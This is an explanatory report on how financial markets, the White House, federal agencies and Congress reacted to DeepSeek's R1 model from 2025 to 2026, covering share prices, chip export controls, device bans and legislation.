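Surface Area, a business newsletter, blames inattention for investors' slow reaction to R1 and calls the delay perhaps the biggest "dropped ball" in memory by financial journalists and traders. Inattention fits the evidence better than the kinder explanation that investors were sensibly waiting for outsiders to test DeepSeek's claims. Test results came in throughout the week, and if investors had been following them, prices should have started to slip on Tuesday or Wednesday. Instead, AI shares rose. However, a trader who did understand R1 also had little reason to sell before others were likely to.

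Social media posts show a similar delay. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked mentions of DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky from 1 January to 1 March 2025. Groups close to the subject, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, posted slightly more about it soon after 20 January. Groups less close to the subject posted little about it until 27 January. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after that date.

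The researchers also estimated how people came to the topic. In their model, the rate at which a silent user starts posting about it is

rate = β × (followed accounts now posting about it) + μ

β measures how easily the topic spreads between users, and μ measures the influence of news from outside the network. The estimate of μ for 27 January includes only users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek at the time. Outside influence was about 19 times its usual level among AI researchers, 110 times among political scientists and 342 times among economists. The ratio for AI researchers is probably lower partly because many were already discussing DeepSeek.

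The study uses 27 January as its event date because of the app ranking, the market fall and the press coverage, so its results can't show which of these drew people's attention. By the time most groups peaked, the crash was a large part of the news. Bluesky users are also a poor stand-in for fund managers or officials. But the study suggests that for a week mainly specialists discussed R1, even though anyone could download it.

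### What fell on 27 January

Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value that Monday, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history, Carew and colleagues reported. The loss was more than double the record Nvidia had set the previous September.

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the sell-off with the market's reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Each figure below is the change in closing price from the first day of the window to the last. For R1, this covers only Monday's trading and leaves out Friday's drop. Nvidia lost nearly 20% from Thursday's close to Monday's.

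| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
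| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

These are raw returns, so they include any movement the shares might have made anyway. Taboga chose the windows from market commentary, which makes their start and end dates somewhat arbitrary. Both windows fell in an earnings season, when companies report quarterly results. The July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that such events could have added to the effect of a release or hidden part of it, so either model's effect could have been smaller or larger than the fall measured.

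The link between DeepSeek and the January 2025 fall is fairly secure, because investors and analysts gave it as the reason during the selling. President Trump also threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips that Monday, but this can't have started the fall, which began in Asia and spread to Europe before New York opened.

Nvidia's shares could fall a long way without investors expecting chip sales to collapse. Carew and colleagues put their price at 56 times earnings, which is a price for profits many years away. The simplest valuation formula assumes that profits grow at a steady rate for ever:

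price / earnings = 1 / (required return − growth rate)

A price of 56 times earnings implies a gap of about 1.8 percentage points between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If expected growth drops by only about 0.4 of a point, the gap widens to about 2.2 points and the price falls 17%. The exact number means little because the calculation assumes steady growth forever, which no company achieves. But when a price depends this heavily on the distant future, a modest change in investors' expectations can reduce a company's market value by half a trillion dollars.

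### Why investors sold chips and power

The pattern of losses suggests investors were thinking more about demand for computing than about China's strength. Some of the worst losses were at companies with no Chinese AI rival. Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%. The power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy, whose shares had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, fell 28.3% and 20.8%.

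Meta and Amazon, which develop AI models but are also among Nvidia's biggest customers, rose slightly. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* adds that Apple rose too. Investors who feared that Chinese models would overtake American ones had a good reason to sell Meta, but those who expected AI to need fewer chips had much less reason to, since Meta's costs might fall. Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who had never seen such a gap between panic in chip shares and a much milder sell-off in other technology shares.

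Worry about Chinese power might even have been a reason to buy chip shares, because a government that fears falling behind in a technology tends to spend more on it. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted that same Monday that DeepSeek would push Washington towards more support for American AI (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

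This evidence is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most directly threatened by a cheap rival, had no publicly traded shares. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, fell only 2.1%, but most of its business lay elsewhere. Some investors may well have thought R1 was terrible news for American AI labs but had no good way to trade on that view.

### How the bet on chip demand turned out

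The sellers' reasoning had two steps. The first, that a strong model could be made and run with less computing than they had assumed, was broadly right. The second, that the world would therefore buy fewer chips, depended on how people responded to lower prices:

total computing = computing per task × number of tasks

If the computing needed for each task falls by three quarters, demand for chips still grows as long as people run more than four times as many tasks. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion that January made the point that lower costs could increase use and still require vast computing power. R1 was an example of why use might grow, since it wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered.

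The sellers also treated the fall in costs as a surprise, though some of it was routine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model three or four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due at about that time, and V3 was close to the trend. Amodei was writing about a competitor, but his argument does not depend on V3 being a bad model.

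Demand for chips kept growing. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American labs' share of that traffic fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their closed models still grew nearly fortyfold.

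Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The revenue figures show that the feared fall in demand had not arrived by April 2026, but they don't show that cheaper models caused the growth. Companies were also training larger models and building agents that use far more tokens per task. OpenRouter's popularity probably explains some of the growth in its traffic. Nvidia might have sold even more without DeepSeek's savings.

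Share prices recovered well before the revenue figures came in. Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion again by Thursday 30 January, as Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out, and the Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days. A year after the crash, Nvidia's shares were up 60%, according to Sherwood News. Daniel Morgan, a fund manager whose firm owned nearly a million Nvidia shares, was among those who called the sell-off an overreaction at the time. He was right about the price, but partly for a wrong reason, since he believed DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres.

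### Later Chinese releases

Investors hardly reacted to DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026, although it was far more capable than R1, so capability alone doesn't explain the crash after R1. BusinessWorld attributed the muted reaction to markets having grown used to cheap Chinese models. V4 mostly confirmed what investors had come to believe after R1 surprised them.

Kimi K3's release coincided with a sharp market fall, without the week's delay that followed R1's. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that the model had been available for only hours and that Moonshot would not release its weights until 27 July. Outsiders could therefore try K3 through Moonshot's own service but could not yet run or inspect it independently. Investors had taken days to react to R1, even though anyone could test it thoroughly, but eighteen months later they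 reacted at once to a model that outsiders had barely begun to examine. The memory of January 2025 probably made them quicker to sell.

The index falls were almost the same size, but the largest losses were at other Chinese AI companies. Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, lost over a third of its value. Taboga's explanation starts with price. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and it used a lot of tokens. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437, which was 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 therefore gave investors little reason to think that AI would need fewer chips, but it did give Zhipu's and MiniMax's customers an alternative. The share prices of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other sources of income, barely moved.

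That explanation is plausible, but the two episodes are less alike than the matching index figures suggest. The July window covers two trading days and the January window only one. The Next Web blamed the July fall on K3, but also on the Iran war, fears about interest rates, and weak results from Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC. Taboga also has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so the comparison can't show whether R1 would have hurt rival Chinese labs just as badly.

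Strong new models are normally good news for companies tied to AI, so the market's fall in January 2025 was unusual. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares had moved with growth in AI use. Around releases of new models from frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days.

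In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight, and looked mainly at government bonds. A bond's yield is the return it pays at its current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up. Björkegren added up the unusual daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, long enough to capture a late reaction like the one to R1. Yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. When both kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

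The fall around closed models is the firmer result, because in some checks the rise around open models was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Björkegren offers several possible explanations, including that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest. The results for shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. American technology shares did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but much of that difference disappeared in the full sample.

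Whether an open model came from China made no meaningful difference to bond yields. This supports the view that investors were not reacting to Chinese power as such, although bond yields are a very indirect measure of it. On 27 January 2025, ten-year Treasury yields fell as investors sought safe assets. This was the opposite of the usual pattern around open releases, which suggests that the panic in shares was driving bond prices that day.

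### Whether officials reacted to the model or to prices

DeepSeek also became a major subject in Washington in the week of 27 January. Meyer describes the Trump administration as apparently blindsided, like investors. The first official remarks in Meyer's account, including Trump's "wake-up call", date from the day of the crash. V3 had gone unnoticed in Washington, according to one newsletter writer who follows AI policy there. The writer, who publishes From the New World, never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024 and says that late January was "when everything changed".

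Besides publicity, the crash may have given officials who couldn't judge a language model a sign that people with money at stake were taking it seriously. Selling Nvidia at a 17% loss is expensive if the seller is wrong, so it resembles a costly signal and is more persuasive than an engineer's excited post. But investors were mostly betting on how many chips the world would buy, so an official who took the $593 billion loss as a measure of Chinese strength was misreading it. The two ideas were easy to confuse. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a roundup of expert views published that Friday, moves directly from the fall in technology shares to the argument that export controls had failed.

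The week of silence before the crash is weak evidence of what Washington thought of R1. The new administration took office on the day R1 came out, and officials in their first week had many other reasons not to comment on a Chinese language model. Congress had less reason to stay silent, since members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party were already following the subject. The committee had written to the Commerce Department about AI export rules on 2 January, and it wrote to the national security adviser about DeepSeek on 29 January, two days after prices fell.

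That letter, from the House Select Committee on China (2025), never mentions share prices. It discusses the chips DeepSeek used, cites the V3 technical report and quotes DeepSeek's privacy policy on storing user data in China. In it, the committee also asks the White House to consider restricting sales of Nvidia's H20. That would cost Nvidia money, so politicians worried mainly about its share price would be unlikely to suggest it. The committee's reasons therefore came from the model and its maker, but the letter doesn't show what prompted the committee to write that week. People often learn about something from the financial news and then argue about it on other grounds. Most likely, the crash led many officials to start paying attention to DeepSeek, and they responded with concerns they already had about chips and data.

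Dated records could help show whether officials were responding to R1 itself or to the market crash. If emails, briefing papers or meeting notes from 21 to 24 January show officials already preparing a response to R1, the model was enough to prompt one. If DeepSeek first appears in the records on Monday the 27th, the crash looks like the trigger, although it would be hard to rule out the app's rise to first place the day before.

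Washington's response to V4 is another test of whether officials follow share prices. V4 was much stronger than R1 but caused no crash, so a strong response would count against the idea. Silence would be harder to interpret, because by April 2026 officials had had as long as investors to get used to good Chinese models.

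## What the White House and federal agencies did

President Trump talked about DeepSeek at a dinner for House Republicans on 27 January 2025. He began speaking at 5:33 p.m., about an hour and a half after the New York exchanges closed, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). Fortune reported that Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industries and said they needed to be "laser-focused" on winning. He also called cheaper AI "a positive" and hoped American companies would find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions".

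Remarks like these are weak evidence of worry because speakers can make them without giving anything up. A response that involves a sacrifice, such as a binding rule or a lost sale, is better evidence.

### The first remarks

The same day, David Sacks, the venture capitalist in charge of AI policy at the White House, posted that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". Meyer reports that Sacks also took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, arguing that China put no such restrictions on its own companies. Meyer adds that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI.

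On 28 January the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated Trump's description of DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" and said the National Security Council was looking into what it meant for national security.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, went further at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January, saying that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls, built its model with Nvidia chips and taken American intellectual property. He wanted Chinese companies to stop using American tools to compete with America, and he argued that export controls would not work without tariffs to back them up. Nvidia, however, had told Fortune that DeepSeek's computing power was "fully export control compliant".

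They all tied R1 to something they already wanted. Sacks had opposed Biden's order, Lutnick favoured tariffs, and Trump wanted American companies to win while spending less. An official who was barely worried about DeepSeek could have made most of these remarks. Lutnick's are slightly better evidence of concern, because he was about to run the department that administers export controls and senators could later hold him to what he said.

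### Bans on government devices

Federal agencies acted within days, mostly by email. CNBC reported that the Navy had told its personnel on Friday 24 January not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. That was three days before the market crash, so at least one part of the government was not reacting to the crash. The email is weaker evidence of how the White House reacted, because a Navy spokesperson connected it with an existing policy on generative AI, which suggests that a security office was applying a standing rule to a newly popular app.

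Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff had connected work computers to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking the site on 28 January. Employees could still use DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an approved platform that did not send their questions to China. NASA's chief AI officer barred DeepSeek from the agency's devices and networks on 31 January because the company's servers were outside the United States.

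Reuters reported in March that Commerce Department staff had received a similar email. ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices* quotes the email's instruction not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

Nobody would have written these bans on DeepSeek without its success. But officials objected to where the data went, and that objection would apply just as well to a mediocre Chinese chatbot that federal employees wanted to use. Congress had banned TikTok, a video app, from federal devices in 2022 on similar grounds. R1's ability mattered mainly because it led people to download the product. Agencies also gave up little, since the service was free and hardly any of their staff had heard of it a month earlier.

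### The H20 licence requirement

The first expensive measure came on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, a procedure that takes effect without a published rule.

According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, made the H20 good for inference because a chip has to read a model's active parameters repeatedly as it produces an answer. Reasoning models need it even more because their answers are so long.

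In the filing, Nvidia forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had already promised to buy. It ultimately booked $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

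DeepSeek's part in the decision is harder to establish. The government said the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", and did not mention DeepSeek as a reason. Feng (2025), in *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China*, describes the restrictions as long planned and notes that NPR had reported a pause in them earlier that month. The government also notified Nvidia on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, so it could have chosen the timing to put pressure on Beijing rather than to respond to R1.

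However, several people had already used DeepSeek to argue for this restriction. The House Select Committee had raised the H20 in its letter of 29 January. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a copy of a Reuters story, quotes an outside group that argued for it in the same terms the government used. The group wrote that the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train V3 probably broke existing limits on chips in Chinese supercomputers, and that Tencent had very likely broken them with H20s. Notebookcheck, a technology site, also links the restriction to official concern about the chips behind DeepSeek, but gives no source.

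R1 most likely helped an existing plan to restrict the H20, which officials had considered before most of them had heard of DeepSeek. R1 gave the plan's supporters a vivid example to use against Nvidia's objections. The example was imperfect because DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, not H20s.

### The summer reversal

The restriction lasted about three months in practice. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the next day that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

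In January Lutnick wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American tools to compete, but by July he wanted them to depend on those tools. DeepSeek had not become less capable in that time, and he cited trade and market share as his reasons for the change.

The reversal did not bring the sales back quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that Nvidia's revenue from customers with Chinese billing addresses had fallen to $2.8 billion in the latest quarter, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Billing addresses are a rough guide to where chips end up. Revenue billed to Singapore had risen 80% to $10.1 billion, and Nvidia said products billed there almost always went elsewhere. Chinese officials had meanwhile begun to discourage companies from buying the H20, saying it might contain back doors.

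### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia's announcement. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the crash, so the United States would have had an AI plan that summer with or without DeepSeek. It lists more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies and has no binding force of its own.

DeepSeek's influence on the plan is easiest to see in the passages on open-weight models. The plan says such models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". It calls for the leading ones to be American and recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power, but it leaves the choice between open and closed release to each developer. Federal support for open weights predated the plan, as a Commerce Department agency had advised against restricting them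 in July 2024. The argument for them had changed by 2025, however, because the most admired open-weight reasoning model was now Chinese, and officials could present openness as a way to keep the world from building on it.

The plan directed CAISI to check how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. It also asked for assessments of back doors and other weaknesses in foreign AI systems. These instructions led to CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation that September. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including features that would let officials verify a chip's location, and for new controls on parts of chipmaking machines. It came out while Lutnick's department was preparing to license the H20.

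### H200 sales

The administration soon went well beyond restoring H20 sales. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the easing to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, China's leader, in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. According to JD Supra, the announcement also covered a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

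The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a regulation, in force from 15 January 2026. A licence was still necessary, but officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The new policy covers chips below limits on memory bandwidth and on a measure called total processing performance:

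total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, below the rule's ceiling of 21,000. The H20 can do about 148 trillion, for a score of about 2,400. Nine months after it stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, the government was ready to consider exports of a chip with more than six times the computing speed.

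The written conditions are strict. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order and will not exceed half the number of the same chips it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from eight places, including Russia and Iran. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States first, where the government can collect its 25% payment, which Trump called a tariff, at the border.

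Officials did not cite DeepSeek in the rule's preamble, where they said they aimed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's under secretary, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials may have had DeepSeek in mind as an example of a Chinese developer they wanted to keep on American chips, but there is no sign of this in the documents, and the summit with Xi is a simpler explanation.

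The policy had very little commercial effect. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that Sacks said China was rejecting the chip. The first licences arrived in May 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. In September, White House spokesperson Kush Desai still described the administration's export controls as the most rigorous in modern history. That description is hard to reconcile with the change from denial to case-by-case review, although officials had also been trying to stop smuggling of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

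Licensed chip sales to China remained in dispute in December 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He has also argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which like Nvidia has a stake in the outcome. Amodei opposed selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them.

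### The listing that did not happen

The Entity List was Washington's most direct tool against DeepSeek as a company. In March 2025 the Commerce Department listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but not DeepSeek. Later that year an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the administration then held the listings back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays the Reuters report that revealed this on 17 June 2026.

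The case against DeepSeek concerned its customers as well as its models. According to Stan, a senior State Department official accused the company in 2025 of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The committee that accepted the case has members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Reuters' sources said that Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese organisations, for fear of raising tensions. Philip Luck, an analyst at CSIS, told Reuters that no names had been added to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

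The delay applied to every Chinese candidate for the Entity List, so the reason for it had little to do with DeepSeek in particular. At least 75 of the candidates whose listings had stalled worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, connects the delay with Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised the Entity List as an abuse of export controls, and Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the pause a positive signal if true.

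Listing DeepSeek would have changed less than it might seem, because Nvidia already needed a licence to sell it advanced chips and no export rule can recall published model weights. A listing would still have extended the licence requirement to more American goods, software and technology, and made approval unlikely. The main harm would have been diplomatic, and the administration chose to avoid it even after its own committee had judged DeepSeek a security risk.

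There is no sign that the listing has happened since. Detailed coverage of the federal ban in October 2026 describes earlier American measures against DeepSeek but does not mention a listing.

### The October 2026 federal ban

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order to remove DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, after an interagency council recommended it. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products at once. They must also remove any they already have, and any other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, or ask for an exception. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) goes through the order's text.

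Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the ban covers contractors and subcontractors as well as departments such as State, Justice and the Treasury. It exempts national security systems, some of which Congress had already addressed in a December 2025 law. The ban is much broader than the emails of early 2025, which each covered one agency. DHS has not said how much it will cost agencies to replace the software, but few can have relied heavily on a product that several had banned the year before.

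DHS gave two main reasons for its ban. The first was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law lets intelligence services demand access to them, and what federal employees type into its apps could reveal useful information. The second was that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app and website, but it doesn't apply to a copy of R1 that an American contractor runs on American machines, because no data then goes to China. To justify banning such copies, DHS has to rely on the risk in the model itself, but the specific flaws it cited were in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack would have been a better argument for this part of the ban.

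Mullin's order was published in October 2026, almost three months after its date of 24 July. Agencies had 60 days from its issue to ask for an exception. If counted from July, that period ended on 22 September, before the order was published and in the same week that Xi began a state visit to Washington. The delay would fit the caution that held back the Entity List, but slow paperwork could also explain it.

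The timing of the July order shows that Washington could act against DeepSeek without a new market shock. DeepSeek's V4 had come out in April without causing a crash. Shares did fall after the release of Kimi K3 in mid-July, a week before Mullin's order, but the 2018 law gives a company 30 days to contest a recommendation, so the process must have begun earlier. But the government did not list V4's ability among its reasons, and the evidence it cited included a House Select Committee report from 2025. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the order and recalled that investigation. The ban looks like a late response to concerns that R1 had raised eighteen months before.

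### How far DeepSeek caused each action

| Date | Action and legal form | Cost | Did officials name DeepSeek? | Stated reason and earlier plans | DeepSeek's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 January 2025 | Remarks by Trump, Sacks, Leavitt and Lutnick | None | Yes | Competition with China; speakers used R1 to support existing policies | Direct cause, along with the crash |
| January–March 2025 | Device bans, by internal email or memo | Close to none | Yes | Data security; the Navy applied an existing AI policy | Direct cause, through the app's popularity |
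| 9 April 2025 | H20 licence requirement, by notice to Nvidia | $4.5 billion charge and lost sales | No | Supercomputer risk; planned earlier | Probably strengthened the case |
| July–August 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Government gives up a restriction for 15% of revenue | Not as a reason | Trade deal and market share | Slight |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan, a non-binding policy document | Mostly staff time | Refers to Chinese models generally | American leadership; Trump ordered it before the crash | Probably shaped the parts on open weights |
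| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 exports, by regulation | Government gives up the presumption of denial for 25% of proceeds | No | American technology leadership; followed a Trump–Xi summit | No visible part |
| 2025–June 2026 | Entity List addition, approved but held back | None so far | Yes | Alleged military and intelligence support; delay to avoid friction | Direct cause of the approval, not of the delay |
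| July–October 2026 | Removal from civilian systems, by DHS order | Some replacement cost | Yes | Data access and possible malware | Direct cause |

The measures that named DeepSeek either cost little or did not take effect. The one measure that cost billions did not name DeepSeek, was already in preparation before R1, and lasted about three months. R1's effect on what officials talked about is therefore much clearer than its effect on what they were willing to pay for.

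### Why R1 supported both tighter controls and looser sales

Someone could reasonably draw either of Lutnick's 2025 positions from R1, although the two sound contradictory. The model showed that a Chinese company could do a great deal with American chips. Washington could respond by cutting off the chips, or by continuing to sell them so that the company keeps depending on American suppliers and doesn't take its business to Huawei.

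The choice can be put as a rough sum:

net gain from selling = revenue + influence − (1 − s) × harm

Here influence is the value to the United States of having Chinese developers build on American technology, and harm is the damage that the extra computing power could do. The letter s stands for the share of that computing power that China would get elsewhere, from Huawei or smugglers, if the United States refused to sell. If revenue is worth 1, influence 2 and harm 10, in arbitrary units, selling makes sense only when s is above 0.7.

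R1 gave officials reasons to raise two of these numbers, harm and influence. If Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, each chip sold does more harm. If their free models are spreading around the world, it matters more whose hardware those models run on. If harm doubles to 20 and influence rises to 5, the break-even value of s is still 0.7, so nobody has a new reason to change sides even though everyone has more at stake.

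Huang and Amodei disagree largely about the value of s, and R1 was poor evidence on that. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips, so nobody had seen what the company could do without them. Each side could cite R1 as a reason for urgency without changing its view of Huawei.

Beijing's power to retaliate also influenced the administration's choices. By the summer of 2025 the administration wanted rare-earth magnets from China, and later it wanted calm before summits. This made any measure that hurt Chinese companies riskier, while banning software in American government offices still carried little risk. This largely explains why, in 2026, the government removed DeepSeek from its own computers but would not put it on the Entity List.

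Officials also had different priorities. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer the day after the crash that national security officials would be less pleased with DeepSeek than people interested in the technology. The interagency committee later supported his prediction by approving the listing, but the officials managing relations with Beijing declined to publish it.

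## What Congress and the states did

Members of Congress could be blunter about DeepSeek than the administration because they didn't have to negotiate with Beijing over magnets or summits, but they had less power to act quickly. Introducing a bill takes a member little more effort than giving a speech, and most bills never leave the committee that first considers them. To become law, a bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and then, normally, the president's signature.

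### Speeches and letters

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke about DeepSeek on the Senate floor on 27 January 2025, the day of the crash. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, he repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment" and said the news was exactly why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress.

Schumer called DeepSeek's release of R1 "today's announcement" a week after it happened. On 3 February, two weeks after the release, the Democratic senator Warren and the Republican senator Hawley (2025) wrote of "last week's release". Both descriptions fit the date of the crash better than the date of the release. These small errors support the view that many members first noticed DeepSeek because share prices fell.

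Some senators questioned DeepSeek's claims. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asking whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed. John Cornyn, a Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying. Warner's staff could have checked by testing the published model. Cornyn's doubt was more reasonable if it concerned the training cost. Cornyn also saw a benefit, since American companies could build on an open model.

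Senators disagreed about who was to blame. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the Biden administration's AI policies had held America back. Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley thought Biden's export controls had been too weak, and blamed corporate lobbying for the gaps. The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) quotes them calling DeepSeek "an export control failure".

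In its *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* of 29 January 2025, the House Select Committee on China proposed restricting the H20 and asked for tighter controls on shipments through countries from which chips might reach China. The committee told the White House that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20, although DeepSeek had reported using H800s.

### The first bills and the state bans

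Hawley had already introduced a far more drastic bill in January, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China, according to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. It would also stop Americans from investing in or lending to certain Chinese organisations working on AI. Read literally, the import ban might have applied to Americans who downloaded R1.

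Such a law would have been very expensive for American chip companies, but the bill was still in committee in late April. Two narrower bills were also in committee. The FIGHT China Act would let the government forbid or require notice of some dealings with Chinese companies over AI models. The China Technology Transfer Control Act would let the president control exports of important technologies, including AI. Mintz expected Republicans to wait for the administration's AI Action Plan before settling on an approach.

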